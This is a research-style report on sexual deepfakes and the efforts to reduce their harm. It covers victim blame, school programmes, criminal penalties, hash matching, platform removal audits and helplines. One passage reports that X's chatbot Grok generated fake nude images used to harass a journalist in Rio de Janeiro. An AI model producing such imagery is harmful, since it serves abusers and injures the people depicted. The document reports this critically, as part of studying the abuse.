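Americans blamed victims more than British people and Australians did, so the level of blame isn't fixed by human nature. Eaton and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from more conservative attitudes or from the lack of American laws against making sexual deepfakes at the time, but they tested neither explanation. The Americans also saw less harm and held the perpetrator less responsible. This is encouraging for campaigns because it suggests that people can blame victims less without taking the abuse less seriously.

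Some of the most relevant trials test bystander programmes, which teach people to step in when they see a risk of sexual violence. In 2019 Heather Hensman Kettrey and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of such programmes for students, most of them randomised trials. Participants became less likely to accept myths about rape. They also stepped in more often over the next few months, but this effect had faded by six months. The programmes mainly concern physical assault, which a friend can interrupt. A bystander who sees a deepfake can instead refuse to pass it on, report it, or tell the victim that he is on her side.

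In one study in Parton and Rogers's review, about two thirds of 245 participants had witnessed image-based sexual abuse. They were more likely to act if they felt confident, sympathised with the victim or were friends with her, and less likely if they feared for their safety or worried about how others would react. Parton and Rogers found no study that tested whether blaming the victim makes people less likely to intervene, although many campaigns assume it does.

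Police officers' behaviour may be easier to change than their beliefs. In a 2001 study, Kimberly Lonsway and colleagues gave police recruits extra training on sexual assault. The recruits became better at interviewing people playing victims, but their attitudes barely changed. Such training would help a victim who reports a deepfake, even if it didn't change what the officer thinks of her. An officer can learn to save the evidence, explain what happens next, and avoid asking why she posted the photo.

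Eaton and colleagues want similar training for teachers, health workers and victim support staff. It would cover bias, the harm that digital abuse does, and ways of talking to victims. They say researchers still need to test in experiments whether it reduces blame.

### Lessons from mental health campaigns

The most closely related large body of evidence is on the stigma of mental illness. In 2012 Patrick Corrigan and colleagues combined 72 studies with more than 38,000 participants. Both education and contact with people who had experienced mental illness reduced stigma. Contact worked better for adults, but education, which schools can readily provide, worked better for adolescents.

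The effects are modest. In 2015 Nisha Mehta and colleagues reviewed studies that followed up with participants at least four weeks after a programme. The typical improvement was 0.54 standard deviations in knowledge but only 0.26 in attitudes, and programmes that included contact did no better than the others. Most of this research relies on questionnaires, so it provides weaker evidence of whether people treated anyone better.

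Contact with victims would also be harder to arrange in a campaign about deepfakes. Someone who tells a school assembly about her depression takes a risk, but a deepfake victim who speaks might also lead students to look for the fake nude images of her. An anonymous recording or an actor reading a victim's words would avoid this problem, though perhaps with less effect. A deepfake campaign does have one advantage over mental health campaigns, because it can truthfully say that someone else is to blame.

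Stigma may also fade because the abuse becomes familiar. One Belgian study in Hellevik and colleagues' review found that some groups of teenagers quickly moved on after a picture spread and didn't punish the victim. The researchers thought this might be because sending such pictures had become normal. Of the findings in these reviews, this is the closest to the shrug that Thomas Wells recommends, and it has the same drawback that the person who spread the picture may face little punishment.

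### Warnings aimed at victims

Some campaigns may have made blame worse. *Megan's story*, a short Australian video, warned teenagers about the risks of sending sexual pictures. According to Parton and Rogers, critics objected that it focused on what happened to Megan and blamed her. British police campaigns such as *Safe night out* drew similar complaints, and most such campaigns disappeared quickly after protests.

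The critics were objecting to the campaigns' message, and Parton and Rogers cite no measurement of its effect on viewers, so this doesn't show that the campaigns backfired. But Sciacca and colleagues suggest that teenagers may learn to blame victims partly from sexting campaigns that present victims as guilty. A researcher could test this cheaply by showing the video to half of a group and then asking everyone about a case like Paola's.

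Such a warning is nearly useless against deepfakes, which need only an ordinary photo. The equivalent advice would be to post no photos at all. That would support the view that anyone who posts a photo has given up her rights over it, one of the statements Eaton and colleagues used to measure blame. Schools can still give advice about privacy settings, but they should make clear that the person who makes a deepfake is responsible for it.

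### How much harm could less blame remove?

Nobody has measured what share of the harm comes from blame and stigma. It is unlikely to be close to zero, because the harm includes bullying, exclusion and expulsion by other people. It is also unlikely to be close to 100%, because some harm remains even when nobody is deceived and nobody blames the victim. A range of 20% to 60% seems reasonable, but it is a guess.

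If a programme reduced blame as much as the typical mental health programme improves attitudes, by 0.26 standard deviations, the average blame of a female victim on Eaton and colleagues' scale would fall from 2.35 to about 2.03. Since the scale starts at 1, this would remove nearly a quarter of the blame. British people already blame victims less than Americans do by about the same amount, and British victims still suffer a great deal.

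If the harm from blame and stigma falls in proportion to blame, such a programme would remove about 5% of the total harm at the low end of the range and 14% at the high end. This assumes that it reaches everyone whose reaction matters to the victim, including her parents, and that the effect lasts. Lowering blame would be worth paying for, but it would remove far less than the 50% needed to replace even the crude filter in the worked example.

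A school or employer could stop formally punishing victims as soon as it changes its rules, and a police force can within months retrain the officers who take complaints. Classmates' attitudes would take longer to change, and a school would have to repeat its lessons as new pupils arrived and the effects wore off. Attitudes across a whole country could take decades to change, as attitudes to drink-driving did in Britain.

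## Can education and law change what people are willing to make and share?

Blaming victims less helps only after someone has made a sexual deepfake. Lessons, warnings and criminal penalties could reduce the number made, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. How well these measures work probably depends on why people make sexual deepfakes and whether they already know it is wrong.

### Who makes them, and why

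The best recent figures come from *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. About 3.2% said they had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake, and 18% said they had deliberately looked at one. According to Hedrih's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (2026), the share who had made, shared or threatened to share one was 6.1% in Britain, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States. The overall figure is close to the American one, apparently because the researchers weighted the countries by population. Among men, 29% had deliberately looked at a sexual deepfake, compared with 8% of women.

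*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), a mid-2023 survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, found a rate of 1.8%. The later figure is nearly twice as high, but the two are not directly comparable because the earlier survey covered only videos and a different set of countries. The American figure was 2.6% in both surveys.

In the newer survey, people who had made sexual deepfakes most often said they were experimenting with the technology or showing off. Those who had shared them most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. Only 22% of makers and 26% of sharers said they wanted to destroy the person's reputation, and some did it for money. They most often targeted current or former partners. More sharers had shared pictures of men (56%) than of women (41%), perhaps because jokes between male friends are common.

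The ten Australian perpetrators Flynn and colleagues interviewed gave similar reasons. Luca made sexual fakes of male friends for their stag parties and had some printed on T-shirts. Nova described "a little God like buzz" at being able to create a fake. Louis had passed around real pictures of women as trophies, but he said that his friends admired the fakes for the skill involved and that nobody told him not to send them. Seven of the ten had also abused real images.

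Revenge came up only when a relationship had ended or someone had turned down an advance. After his partner cheated on him and left, Eugene set up fake profiles of the man on three dating apps, put sexual deepfakes in their private folders and gave access to anyone who got in touch.

These motives probably respond to different measures. Someone who wants a laugh from his friends has little reason to continue if they stop laughing, and a warning might stop someone who is only curious. Eugene made the pictures to hurt his former partner, so warning him of that harm would have been useless.

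### Do they know it is harmful?

Most young people already think sexual deepfakes are harmful. For *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), the American child protection organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, and 84% said that deepfake nudes harm the person shown. The other 16% said that they do no harm or that it depends. Those who saw no harm most often said that the pictures aren't real. One 16-year-old girl thought the panic and fear would go away once everyone knew a picture was a deepfake, which is essentially Thomas Wells's argument.

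About 2% of Thorn's sample, or 24 people, had made a deepfake nude of someone else. That is too few to show whether they came mainly from the 16% who doubted the harm. In Thorn's next survey, *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), 2% of 13- to 17-year-olds had made a deepfake nude of someone else, 4% knew that someone had made one depicting them, and 7% had seen one depicting another child.

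Some young people may not know the law. In Thorn's first survey, 19% thought it was legal for a minor to make a deepfake nude of another person. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, says many young suspects claim they did not realise it was a serious offence, though suspects have an obvious reason to say so (The Korea Times, *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*, 2026). When South Korea's education ministry surveyed more than 2,000 students in late 2024, about nine in ten said that making sexual deepfakes was a crime, and more than half thought that students did it for fun.

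People can also believe that sexual deepfakes are harmful and still make an exception for their own. Flynn and colleagues explain this with a 1957 theory by the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza, who listed excuses that let people break a rule they accept. An offender may say that he couldn't help it, that nobody got hurt, that the victim deserved it, that his critics are no better, or that he did it for his friends.

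Several of the perpetrators used such excuses. Malik could see that a sexual deepfake might compromise somebody, but thought his own was fine because it was funny. Deon belonged to an online group where up to 20 people edited and shared a woman's OnlyFans pictures. A couple of members objected, but the others decided that the pictures were "fair game" because she had posted them herself. These men would have learned little from being taught only that deepfakes are harmful. Going through the excuses and asking students to answer them might do more good.

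Opinions about looking at the pictures have more room to change. In all ten countries of the 2023 survey, the typical respondent strongly disagreed that people shouldn't get upset about a deepfake of themselves. But respondents thought viewing was less deserving of punishment than making or sharing. *'It's still abuse'* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026) also found that people condemned pictures made for personal use less than pictures made to be shared. Teaching people that looking is wrong too could help a lot, because someone like Louis makes pictures partly for the audience.

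Another idea is to tell students that very few of their peers do this, in case they think it is normal. Thorn suspects that children overestimate how common it is, because 11% of minors in 2023 thought that friends or classmates had made such pictures. But those minors could be right even if few students make them. If 2% of students have made one, a class of 30 has a 45% chance of including at least one of those students.

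### What school programmes achieve

School programmes are better at changing what students know and think than what they do. In 2017 Lisa De La Rue and colleagues combined 23 studies of programmes against dating violence. The programmes improved knowledge by 0.22 standard deviations and attitudes by 0.14, but had no clear effect on how many students were violent or became victims.

Some trials can't detect a change in behaviour. In Australia, researchers tested ThinkUKnow, a 60- to 90-minute online safety talk by uniformed police officers, in 100 school classes. They randomly assigned each class to answer a questionnaire either before or after the talk. Students answered on the same day, so the trial couldn't measure what they did later. Those who had heard the talk knew more about online safety and were more willing to report abuse to the police. Only the older students were taught about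 image-based abuse, and those who had heard the talk knew no more about it than those who hadn't yet. The talk also had no measurable effect on how likely students thought offenders were to be caught, or on whether they said they would bully someone online.

Longer programmes have sometimes changed behaviour. In a Canadian trial of the Fourth R, a course of 21 lessons on relationships, sex and drugs, David Wolfe and colleagues followed 1,722 students from 20 schools for two and a half years. Among boys, 2.7% of those who took the course reported physical violence against a partner, compared with 7.1% in the other schools. There was no similar reduction among girls. Hannah Gaffney and colleagues reviewed 24 evaluations of programmes against cyberbullying, which is closer to deepfake abuse than dating violence is, and found that they reduced bullying by roughly 10% to 15%.

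How a school responds to abuse may matter more than its lessons. Bruce Taylor and colleagues tested the Shifting Boundaries programme in 30 New York middle schools. Some schools gave lessons about harassment. Others issued orders that kept an offender away from his victim, put up posters and sent staff to the places where students felt unsafe. Some did both. These measures reduced sexual violence with or without the lessons, but the lessons alone did not. The equivalent for deepfakes might be to search for the picture on the first day and separate the boy who made it from the girl in it.

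None of these trials measured whether students made sexual deepfakes, and no published trial seems to have done so. Several related studies are under way:

- *The London Sexual Violence programme to improve attitudes towards harmful behaviours* (Humphrey, Deakin and colleagues, 2026) is the plan for a trial that will randomly assign whole schools. As the title suggests, it is aimed at attitudes.
- ANZCTR's *The respectED Study* (2025) registers an Australian school trial on preventing partner violence and sexual violence among teenagers.
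- The Youth Endowment Fund's *Stop. Think Again. Feasibility Study* (2026) concerns a cheap programme on dating violence and gender-based violence for English schools.

Adding a few anonymous questions about deepfakes to such trials would cost very little.

A weak programme could still be worth its price. Positive Choices, a sex education programme in English schools, cost about £10 a student. It had no measurable effect in its trial, possibly because schools in the comparison group already taught the subject well. Suppose a programme at the same price reduced the making of deepfakes by 15%, about as much as the cyberbullying programmes reduce bullying. In a school of 1,000 students where 2% make deepfakes, it would stop three of the 20 makers. The school would pay about £3,300 for each one stopped, slightly less than the £3,700 at which the Law Commission valued the emotional harm to one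 victim. Such a programme still could not replace even the crude filter in the worked example.

### Warnings to people who go looking

A warning on a search page reaches people just as they are about to act, whereas a lesson may have come months earlier. Flynn and colleagues repeat another team's suggestion that search engines warn people who look for sexual deepfakes. Nobody seems to have tested this, but there have been experiments with other kinds of abusive material.

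Jeremy Prichard and colleagues in Australia set up fake pornography websites and recorded what visitors did. In one experiment, 419 people tried to enter a site that advertised "barely legal" pornography. Some saw no warning, and others saw one of several. The warnings made people less likely to continue, particularly warnings that viewing the material might be illegal.

Another of the team's experiments, closer to deepfake abuse, used a site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded sexual pictures of women. About 60% of the men who saw no warning went on to the upload page, compared with about 40% of those who saw a message that sharing such pictures could be illegal. The researchers could not see whether the men who left shared the pictures somewhere else.

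Pornhub tried a warning on its British site from 2022 to 2023. People who searched for child sexual abuse material saw a message saying it was illegal and a chatbot that offered help to stop. In 82% of these sessions, the user did not appear to search for such material again. The trial had no control group, though, and some people would have stopped anyway.

If a search engine warning deterred a third of the people looking for nudification tools, the same share as in the upload experiment, it would do more than the cyberbullying programmes and cost almost nothing. It would probably work best on people who are curious or want a joke, since they have the least reason to persist. A search company could test this within weeks by showing the warning to a random half of its users. But it wouldn't reach people who already have the app or get a link from a friend.

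### What criminal penalties can do

A criminal law can deter people who fear punishment, and it can also make clear to everyone else that the act is wrong. Making that clear may matter more than deterrence for teenagers who think of sexual deepfakes as a joke. A teacher can say that the deepfakes are illegal, and a boy who doesn't want to join in has an excuse his friends may accept. Random breath testing gave drinkers in New South Wales a similar excuse. Flynn and colleagues think unclear laws and a lack of consequences help perpetrators play down the harm.

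A law can deter people without stopping every offence, as with burglary. Umbach and colleagues were therefore wrong to conclude from their 2023 survey that laws were failing to deter people because offences still occurred in countries that had them. Comparing countries is also weak evidence, because countries are probably more likely to pass such laws once the abuse has become a public problem. Only 0.3% of respondents admitted an offence in Belgium, which had no specific law, compared with 2.4% in Australia, where several states had one.

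Research on deterrence generally finds that the chance of being caught matters more than the length of the sentence. For sexual deepfakes, that chance depends largely on whether victims report the offense. For example, if 10% of victims go to the police, and the police identify the offender in 80% of reported cases, the chance of being caught is 8%. Solving every reported case would raise it only to 10%, while doubling the share of victims who report would raise it to 16%. In Thorn's first survey, the share of victims who reported the offender to the police was 32 percentage points lower than the share of other young people who expected they would report one. Police who tell victims to delete the photo therefore weaken the law's deterrent effect as well as failing those victims.

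### South Korea after August 2024

South Korea is the best place to study the effects of tougher laws because it acted quickly and its police publish figures. In August 2024, people discovered Telegram chat rooms where members shared sexual deepfakes of people they knew, according to The Korea Herald. Many victims were students and teachers. On 28 August, the police began a special crackdown.

South Korea's existing law covered only pictures made "for the purpose of dissemination", according to NPR's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024), so a maker could say he had meant to keep the picture to himself. The arrest rate in 2023 was 48%, and courts suspended the sentences of about half of those they tried. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in the country, argues that weak responses and online norms helped make such abuse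 seem normal.

Within weeks, the National Assembly changed the law, and the changes took effect in October 2024. Prosecutors no longer have to show that the maker intended to share the picture. The maximum sentence for making or distributing such a picture rose from five years in prison to seven. Possessing, buying, storing or knowingly watching one became a crime, with a maximum sentence of three years. Schools gave extra lessons on the subject, and the police sent alerts to schools and parents.

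The table shows how often people reported these crimes to the police. The figures come from The Star's *Police* (2024), The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day*, The Korea Times (2024) and, for the last row, its 2026 article.

| Period | Reports per day |
|---|---|
| 2021 to 2023 | 0.5 |
| January to 27 August 2024 | 1.9 |
| 28 August to 25 September 2024 | 12.7 |
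| 7 to 13 September 2024 (within the same month) | 17.6 |
| 18 to 25 October 2024 | 2.9 |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 4.3 |

The number of reports is the number of offences multiplied by the share that victims report. Offending can't plausibly have risen sevenfold in the week the crackdown began, so most of that jump must have come from more victims coming forward, some of them about older pictures. The fall in October is harder to interpret. The police credited their arrests, but the backlog of older cases may also have run out as news coverage declined.

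Police received about 2.3 times as many reports per day in the year after the new law as they did before the crackdown. Offending could have fallen or risen over that time, depending on how much more likely victims became to report it. It would have fallen by about a quarter if victims had become three times as likely to report, but risen by about 15% if they had become only twice as likely.

Arrests have the same problem, because they depend on police effort as well as on crime. Financial News reports 1,438 deepfake suspects for November 2024 to October 2025, or about 120 a month. ThreatCluster's *South Korea Arrests 419 Suspects in Major Deepfake Crime Crackdown* covers January to July 2026, and its total is about 60 a month. The drop might be the first sign of a real decline, or it might reflect a narrower count, because the earlier figure includes sexual material about children made with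 deepfake tools and the later one may not. Even official totals for a single year are hard to reconcile. Yoon's *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by South Korean teens nearly double* (2025) gives 548 deepfake cases for 2024, but police had already received 812 reports by late September, according to The Korea Times (2024).

The chance of being caught after a report seems to have risen. Police solved 1,462 of the 1,827 deepfake crimes in the wider count, or 80%, compared with an arrest rate of 48% in 2023. They did so even though foreign messaging services and platforms answered only 58% of police requests for data during the later crackdown, as The Korea Times reports.

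There is little sign that teenagers stopped committing deepfake sex crimes. They made up 411 of the 506 suspects arrested in 2024 up to late October, or 81%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year*. Moon's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025) reports that their share fell to nearly 62% in the following 12 months. The total number of suspects grew so much, however, that the number of teenagers still rose from about 41 a month to about 74, though better policing could explain all of that increase.

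An anonymous survey would be a better test than police records. In mid-2023, 3.1% of the South Korean adults surveyed by Umbach and colleagues said they had been victims of deepfake pornography. Repeating the survey and including students would show whether the abuse has become less common, even if the share of victims who go to the police has changed.

### Britain's offence of creating a picture

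Döring and Le (2026) list the United Kingdom and Italy among the countries that have made it a crime both to produce and to distribute sexual deepfakes, while Germany plans to. In England and Wales, sharing one without consent was already an offence. Since February 2026, it has also been an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Prosecutors must show that the person in the picture did not consent and that the defendant did not reasonably believe she did. They don't have to prove that he wanted to upset her, or that he planned to show the picture to anyone. (If the picture shows a child, the older and much harsher law on indecent images of children applies.)

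The British offence carries a maximum sentence of six months in prison, compared with seven years in South Korea. It doesn't cover people who only look at a picture, but the South Korean law does. If 18% of adults have deliberately looked at sexual deepfakes, no police force could prosecute more than a tiny fraction of them. A ban on viewing is therefore mainly a statement that viewing is wrong, and people may stop taking it seriously if they never hear of a prosecution.

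The British offence is too new for anyone to know whether it deters people. A man who makes a picture and keeps it on his own computer is unlikely to be caught. The offence should be more useful once a picture has spread, because the police can charge the person who made it even if they can't prove he posted it. The law is also stricter than public opinion, as Britain's drink-driving law was before attitudes changed.

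### When the offender is a child

The threat of prison is weaker when so many offenders are children. Of the 506 people arrested in South Korea in 2024 up to late October, 78 were too young for criminal punishment. Prosecuting those who are old enough may not stop them from reoffending. In 2010 Anthony Petrosino and colleagues combined 29 trials involving more than 7,000 young offenders, mostly accused of less serious crimes. Those who went through the juvenile courts were no less likely to reoffend than those whom the authorities let off or sent to a programme instead, and may have been slightly more likely. These trials don't show whether prosecutions deter other teenagers, and none of them concerned deepfakes.

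Severe penalties might also discourage reporting. A girl may want the pictures to stop but not want a classmate to go to prison, and a head teacher may be reluctant to call the police about a 14-year-old. Henry and colleagues recommend adding restorative justice, in which the offender acknowledges what he did and tries to make amends. This should be the victim's choice, since many girls would not want to sit in a room with the boy who made the pictures.

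Schools can impose consequences sooner than a court can. In May 2026 a South Korean student allegedly made and shared sexual deepfakes of three female classmates. The Asia Business Daily reports that police found evidence on the student's phone and passed the case to prosecutors, while the school's violence committee ordered the student to move to another school. Victims often end up changing schools themselves, so moving the accused student lets the three girls stay, even if it doesn't change his behaviour.

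## What can be repaired after an image spreads, and who does the work?

Moving a boy to another school doesn't remove the copies of the pictures he made from other people's phones. Somebody has to find those copies, persuade websites to delete them and help the girl they depict. At present, the girl herself does much of that work.

### Finding out

A victim can't report a picture she doesn't know about. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe how victims find out about one through an online search, a friend or a stranger. Some then pay a company to keep scanning the web for more.

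Sexual deepfakes are particularly easy to miss. The Revenge Porn Helpline, which supports adults in the UK, heard from 4,390 people by phone or email in 2025 but received only 63 reports of synthetic sexual images being shared. Mortimer explains in *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* that people often make these images to win their peers' approval, so the woman depicted may never hear of them.

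Children seem to find out more often, perhaps because the pictures go around at school. Report Remove, a British service for children, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

Once a victim knows about the picture, she has to look for a way to report it to every site that hosts it. Some sites offer no contact details.

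### How hash matching works

Many victims don't want to send an intimate picture to a stranger to have it blocked. StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL developed with Meta, shares a digital fingerprint of the picture, called a *hash*, instead of the picture itself.

1. The victim selects the picture on her own phone or computer.
2. Software on that device calculates the hash, a string of digits that depends on what the picture looks like. The picture itself never leaves the device.
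3. StopNCII sends the hash to the platforms that take part.
4. Each platform calculates a hash for every picture its users upload and compares it with the list.
5. If two hashes match, the platform checks the picture against its rules and can block it.

For photos, StopNCII uses hashes that come out similar when two pictures look similar. One type, PDQ, consists of 256 ones and zeros. The hashes of two unrelated pictures will differ in about half of these digits, while the hash of a resized copy may differ from the original's in only a few. A platform might treat two pictures as the same if no more than about 30 digits differ. A higher limit would catch more altered copies but also flag more unrelated pictures. For videos, StopNCII uses a hash that changes completely if the file changes at all, so it won't match a shortened clip to the original.

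By November 2025 people were using StopNCII.org to protect 2 million images, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). That figure counts the pictures victims submitted and doesn't show how many uploads the platforms blocked.

Hash matching has several gaps, and some are worse for deepfakes than for real pictures:

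- Cropping a photo or adding a filter can change its hash enough to avoid a match.
- A new fake has a new hash, even if it comes from the same photo. A boy whose first picture is blocked can make another in minutes.
- The partners include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit, Snapchat, X and Pornhub, but sites that exist to share pictures without consent have no reason to join.
- The service doesn't cover private messages. Email, direct messages and similar channels made up 19.6% of the places where the Helpline's clients found their pictures in 2025.
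- The victim needs a copy of the picture. A woman whose ex-partner leaks a photo she once sent him may still have the original, but a girl who has only heard about a deepfake has nothing to hash.

The last gap also affects the service that NCMEC, an American child protection organisation, runs for people who were under 18 in the picture. The service would have been little help in Thibodaux, where the school found no copy.

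### An audit of X

Without a hash, a victim has to ask the platform to delete the picture. Li and colleagues tested how X responds to such requests, using five AI-generated nude pictures of women. They checked with facial recognition and reverse image searches that the pictures didn't resemble any real person. Ten new accounts then each posted all five pictures, making 50 posts.

The researchers posed as the women and reported half of the posts as non-consensual nudity, which X's own rules prohibit. They reported the other half as copyright infringement. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law, requires platforms to act promptly on valid copyright complaints.

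| | Copyright complaints | Non-consensual nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | None removed |
| Fastest removal | About 13 hours | None removed |
| Accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |

The posts averaged eight views each, and X might respond faster to a picture that is spreading quickly. The copyright complaints were also longer, because X had asked for more information during a pretest. But neither detail is likely to explain a difference of 25 to 0. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (2026), Li told Hindi that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't".

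X does sometimes remove images without a copyright complaint. In early 2026, more than 20 accounts attacked Julie, a journalist in Rio de Janeiro, with fake nudes generated by X's chatbot Grok. X took the pictures down when she reported them, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat*. Many of the accounts were bots or had no identifiable owner, so she couldn't find out who was behind them.

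Copyright is a poor solution for deepfakes. It normally belongs to whoever took the photo, so a woman might have a claim if someone altered her selfie, but a girl whose fake came from a school portrait probably would not. X also passes the complainant's name, email address and street address to the person who posted the picture, so a woman who has moved away from a violent ex-partner would reveal her new address to him if she complained about a picture he posted.

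In pretests, Li and colleagues found that a successful report removed only the reported copy of a picture. Identical copies stayed online, including copies on the same account.

### The Take It Down Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives American victims a legal right to have images removed within 48 hours, without relying on copyright. Platforms must offer a way to request removal, and a valid request also covers any identical copies they know of. The removal duty applies to deepfakes as well as real pictures. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and can seek up to $53,088 for each violation. In *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026), the FTC suggests that platforms give each request a number and keep the victim informed.

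A 48-hour limit is much better than three weeks without a response, but it is still slow compared with how fast pictures spread. Li and colleagues cite research in which attention to online content peaked within 30 hours. A platform that takes the full 48 hours may therefore delete a picture after most of its audience has seen it.

Most large platforms had a way to report deepfakes by the deadline. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and platforms between 12 and 19 May 2026 and found a reporting route on all except Apple's App Store. Some routes were hard to find. Bluesky filed deepfakes under "Adult content" and seemed to offer no option to people without an account. The reviewers could not find an option for deepfakes inside the Snapchat app.

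A reporting form doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on the reports, as X showed in 2024. Repeating Li and colleagues' audit on all 16 platforms would take few resources and would test whether each one acts on reports.

The first enforcement actions mostly concerned the worst offenders. In April 2026, James Strahler became the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal provisions, after pleading guilty to publishing deepfakes. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and had harassed his victims by phone and online. NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* reports that the government has also seized two websites, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com. NCOSE, an American group that campaigns against pornography and lobbied for the Act, sees this as an important victory.

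The FTC has warned 12 companies offering nudification tools that they appear to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal. These warnings are not formal findings. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not seem to have announced any lawsuit or fine under the removal duty, and there seem to be no public figures on how many pictures platforms have removed because of it.

### Wrongful removal

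A platform that must act within 48 hours has little time to check whether a request was made in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline, large fines and legal protection for mistaken removals lead platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". She worries that people will use the law against trans people, sex workers who consented to their pictures, and political speech. President Trump told Congress that he would "use that bill for myself too".

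A rough calculation supports her concern. Suppose keeping a picture online is worth $5 to a platform (an invented number) and the FTC fines it $53,088 for every valid request it ignores. Deleting the picture is then cheaper unless the request has less than about a 1 in 10,600 chance of being valid. If the FTC catches only one violation in a thousand, that threshold rises to about 1 in 11. A platform that expects no enforcement has no financial reason to delete anything.

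Pfefferkorn expects enforcement to be uneven, with few consequences for platforms close to the administration, particularly X. If she is right, the law could lead platforms that fear penalties to delete legitimate pictures, while protected platforms leave abusive ones online.

Platforms could reduce the damage by hiding a reported picture immediately but letting the person who posted it object before deleting it for good. Wrongly hiding a nude picture for a few days usually does much less harm than leaving an abusive one online. But a sex worker loses income during those days, and a political cartoon may stay hidden through an election. Researchers could measure wrongful removals by including some false reports in the next audit.

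### Reporting a picture only once

The UK government has chosen the same 48-hour limit, with fines of up to 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue. It also wants to spare victims from reporting the same picture more than once, so the Crime and Policing Act 2026 requires intimate images shared without consent to be hashed, and requires companies to share the hashes with each other. The Act also creates a register of confirmed images.

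The register may eventually help with foreign websites that ignore removal requests. Revenge Porn Helpline's *What to do when your content cannot be removed* explains that some sites publish no contact details and their hosting companies don't always reply. Victims can ask Google, Bing and Yahoo to drop the page from search results for their name, which makes the picture harder to find but leaves it online. Internet companies can already hide child sexual abuse material and terrorist content that a website refuses to delete. The Helpline wanted the same for intimate images of adults, and the new Act requires an evaluation of how best to remove these images.

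Reporting one fake would not protect a victim from new ones, because each has its own hash. Platforms could also search for the victim's face, but they would have to store it and scan everyone else's, which many people would reasonably object to.

### What helplines achieve

The Revenge Porn Helpline's staff report images for the victim, so she doesn't have to keep looking at them. In 2025 they reported 20,841 images for that year's clients, about a third more than the year before, and websites removed over 94% of them. That is a far higher rate than women reporting alone got through X's nudity form in the audit. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, but platforms probably give more attention to experienced staff they know.

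A removal rate of 94% can still leave many women with at least one picture online. If each picture had a 94% chance of removal, independently of the others, a woman with 11 pictures online would have about an even chance of getting them all removed. The remaining pictures are probably concentrated on a few uncooperative sites, so more than half of women with 11 pictures would get them all removed, and a few would have many left.

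The rate is also weak evidence about deepfakes, since so few of the Helpline's cases involve them. A real picture and a deepfake may be equally easy to remove from a large platform, but a site that specialises in deepfakes is unlikely to cooperate.

Growth in demand for the Helpline is hard to judge because most of its recent cases are sessions with a chatbot it launched in 2022. *New online reporting service for victims of intimate image abuse*, from the NPCC, which represents British police chiefs, says that the Helpline's cases rose more than fortyfold, from 521 in 2015 to 22,264 in 2024. Counting only phone calls and emails, the rise was about eightfold. The chatbot is still useful, because the Helpline is open only from 10:00 to 16:00 on weekdays and 60% of enquiries used to come outside office hours.

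Men made up 37% of the people who called or emailed, but only about 1% of the reported pictures showed men. More than half of the men were victims of sexual blackmail, usually by criminal gangs. These victims often need help dealing with the threat before any picture appears, and a removal rate doesn't measure that.

### Counselling and compensation

The Helpline referred 23% of its cases to mental health services in 2025. Clients reported worsening of existing mental health conditions 225 times and suicidal thoughts 50 times. Mortimer's report counts the referrals but doesn't cover what happened afterwards, so it can't show whether the clients recovered. The Helpline could ask clients how they are three months later and compare those whose pictures came down quickly with those who had to wait.

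Counselling deepfake victims also involves a difficulty that may not arise in treatment after a single assault. Julie has intrusive thoughts when she enters a lift full of men, because any of them could have seen the pictures or made them. A therapist can't honestly rule this out. Therapy would have to help her live well with some uncertainty, and faster removal would make that easier by leaving fewer copies to worry about.

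Compensation could pay for therapy, lost earnings and moving house. NCOSE reports that survivors won $12.7 million from one explicit website. But a victim of an anonymous account has nobody to sue, and a 14-year-old offender has no money. Suppose a court may award $150,000, as the stalled DEFIANCE Act would allow. Using invented percentages, if a victim has a 30% chance of identifying the offender, a 50% chance of then winning, and can collect 20% of the award, her claim is worth $4,500 on average, which might be less than her lawyer's fees.

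The FTC's penalties go to the Treasury, so they don't fund help for victims. A government could instead spend such penalties on helplines and counselling, so that victims could get help even when nobody finds an offender who can pay.

### The work that victims do

Li told Hindi that even under the new American law, victims have to search for the pictures, document them, submit reports, check the results and start again when a picture reappears on another site. Ding and colleagues similarly call prevention a game of whack-a-mole.

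Some victims also pay for help they could get free. Indicator cites a review that found that ads for paid services can push the platforms' own forms down the search results. SWGfL's *Charging for NCII Takedown Services* warns that some new AI tools promise victims things that may not be technically possible.

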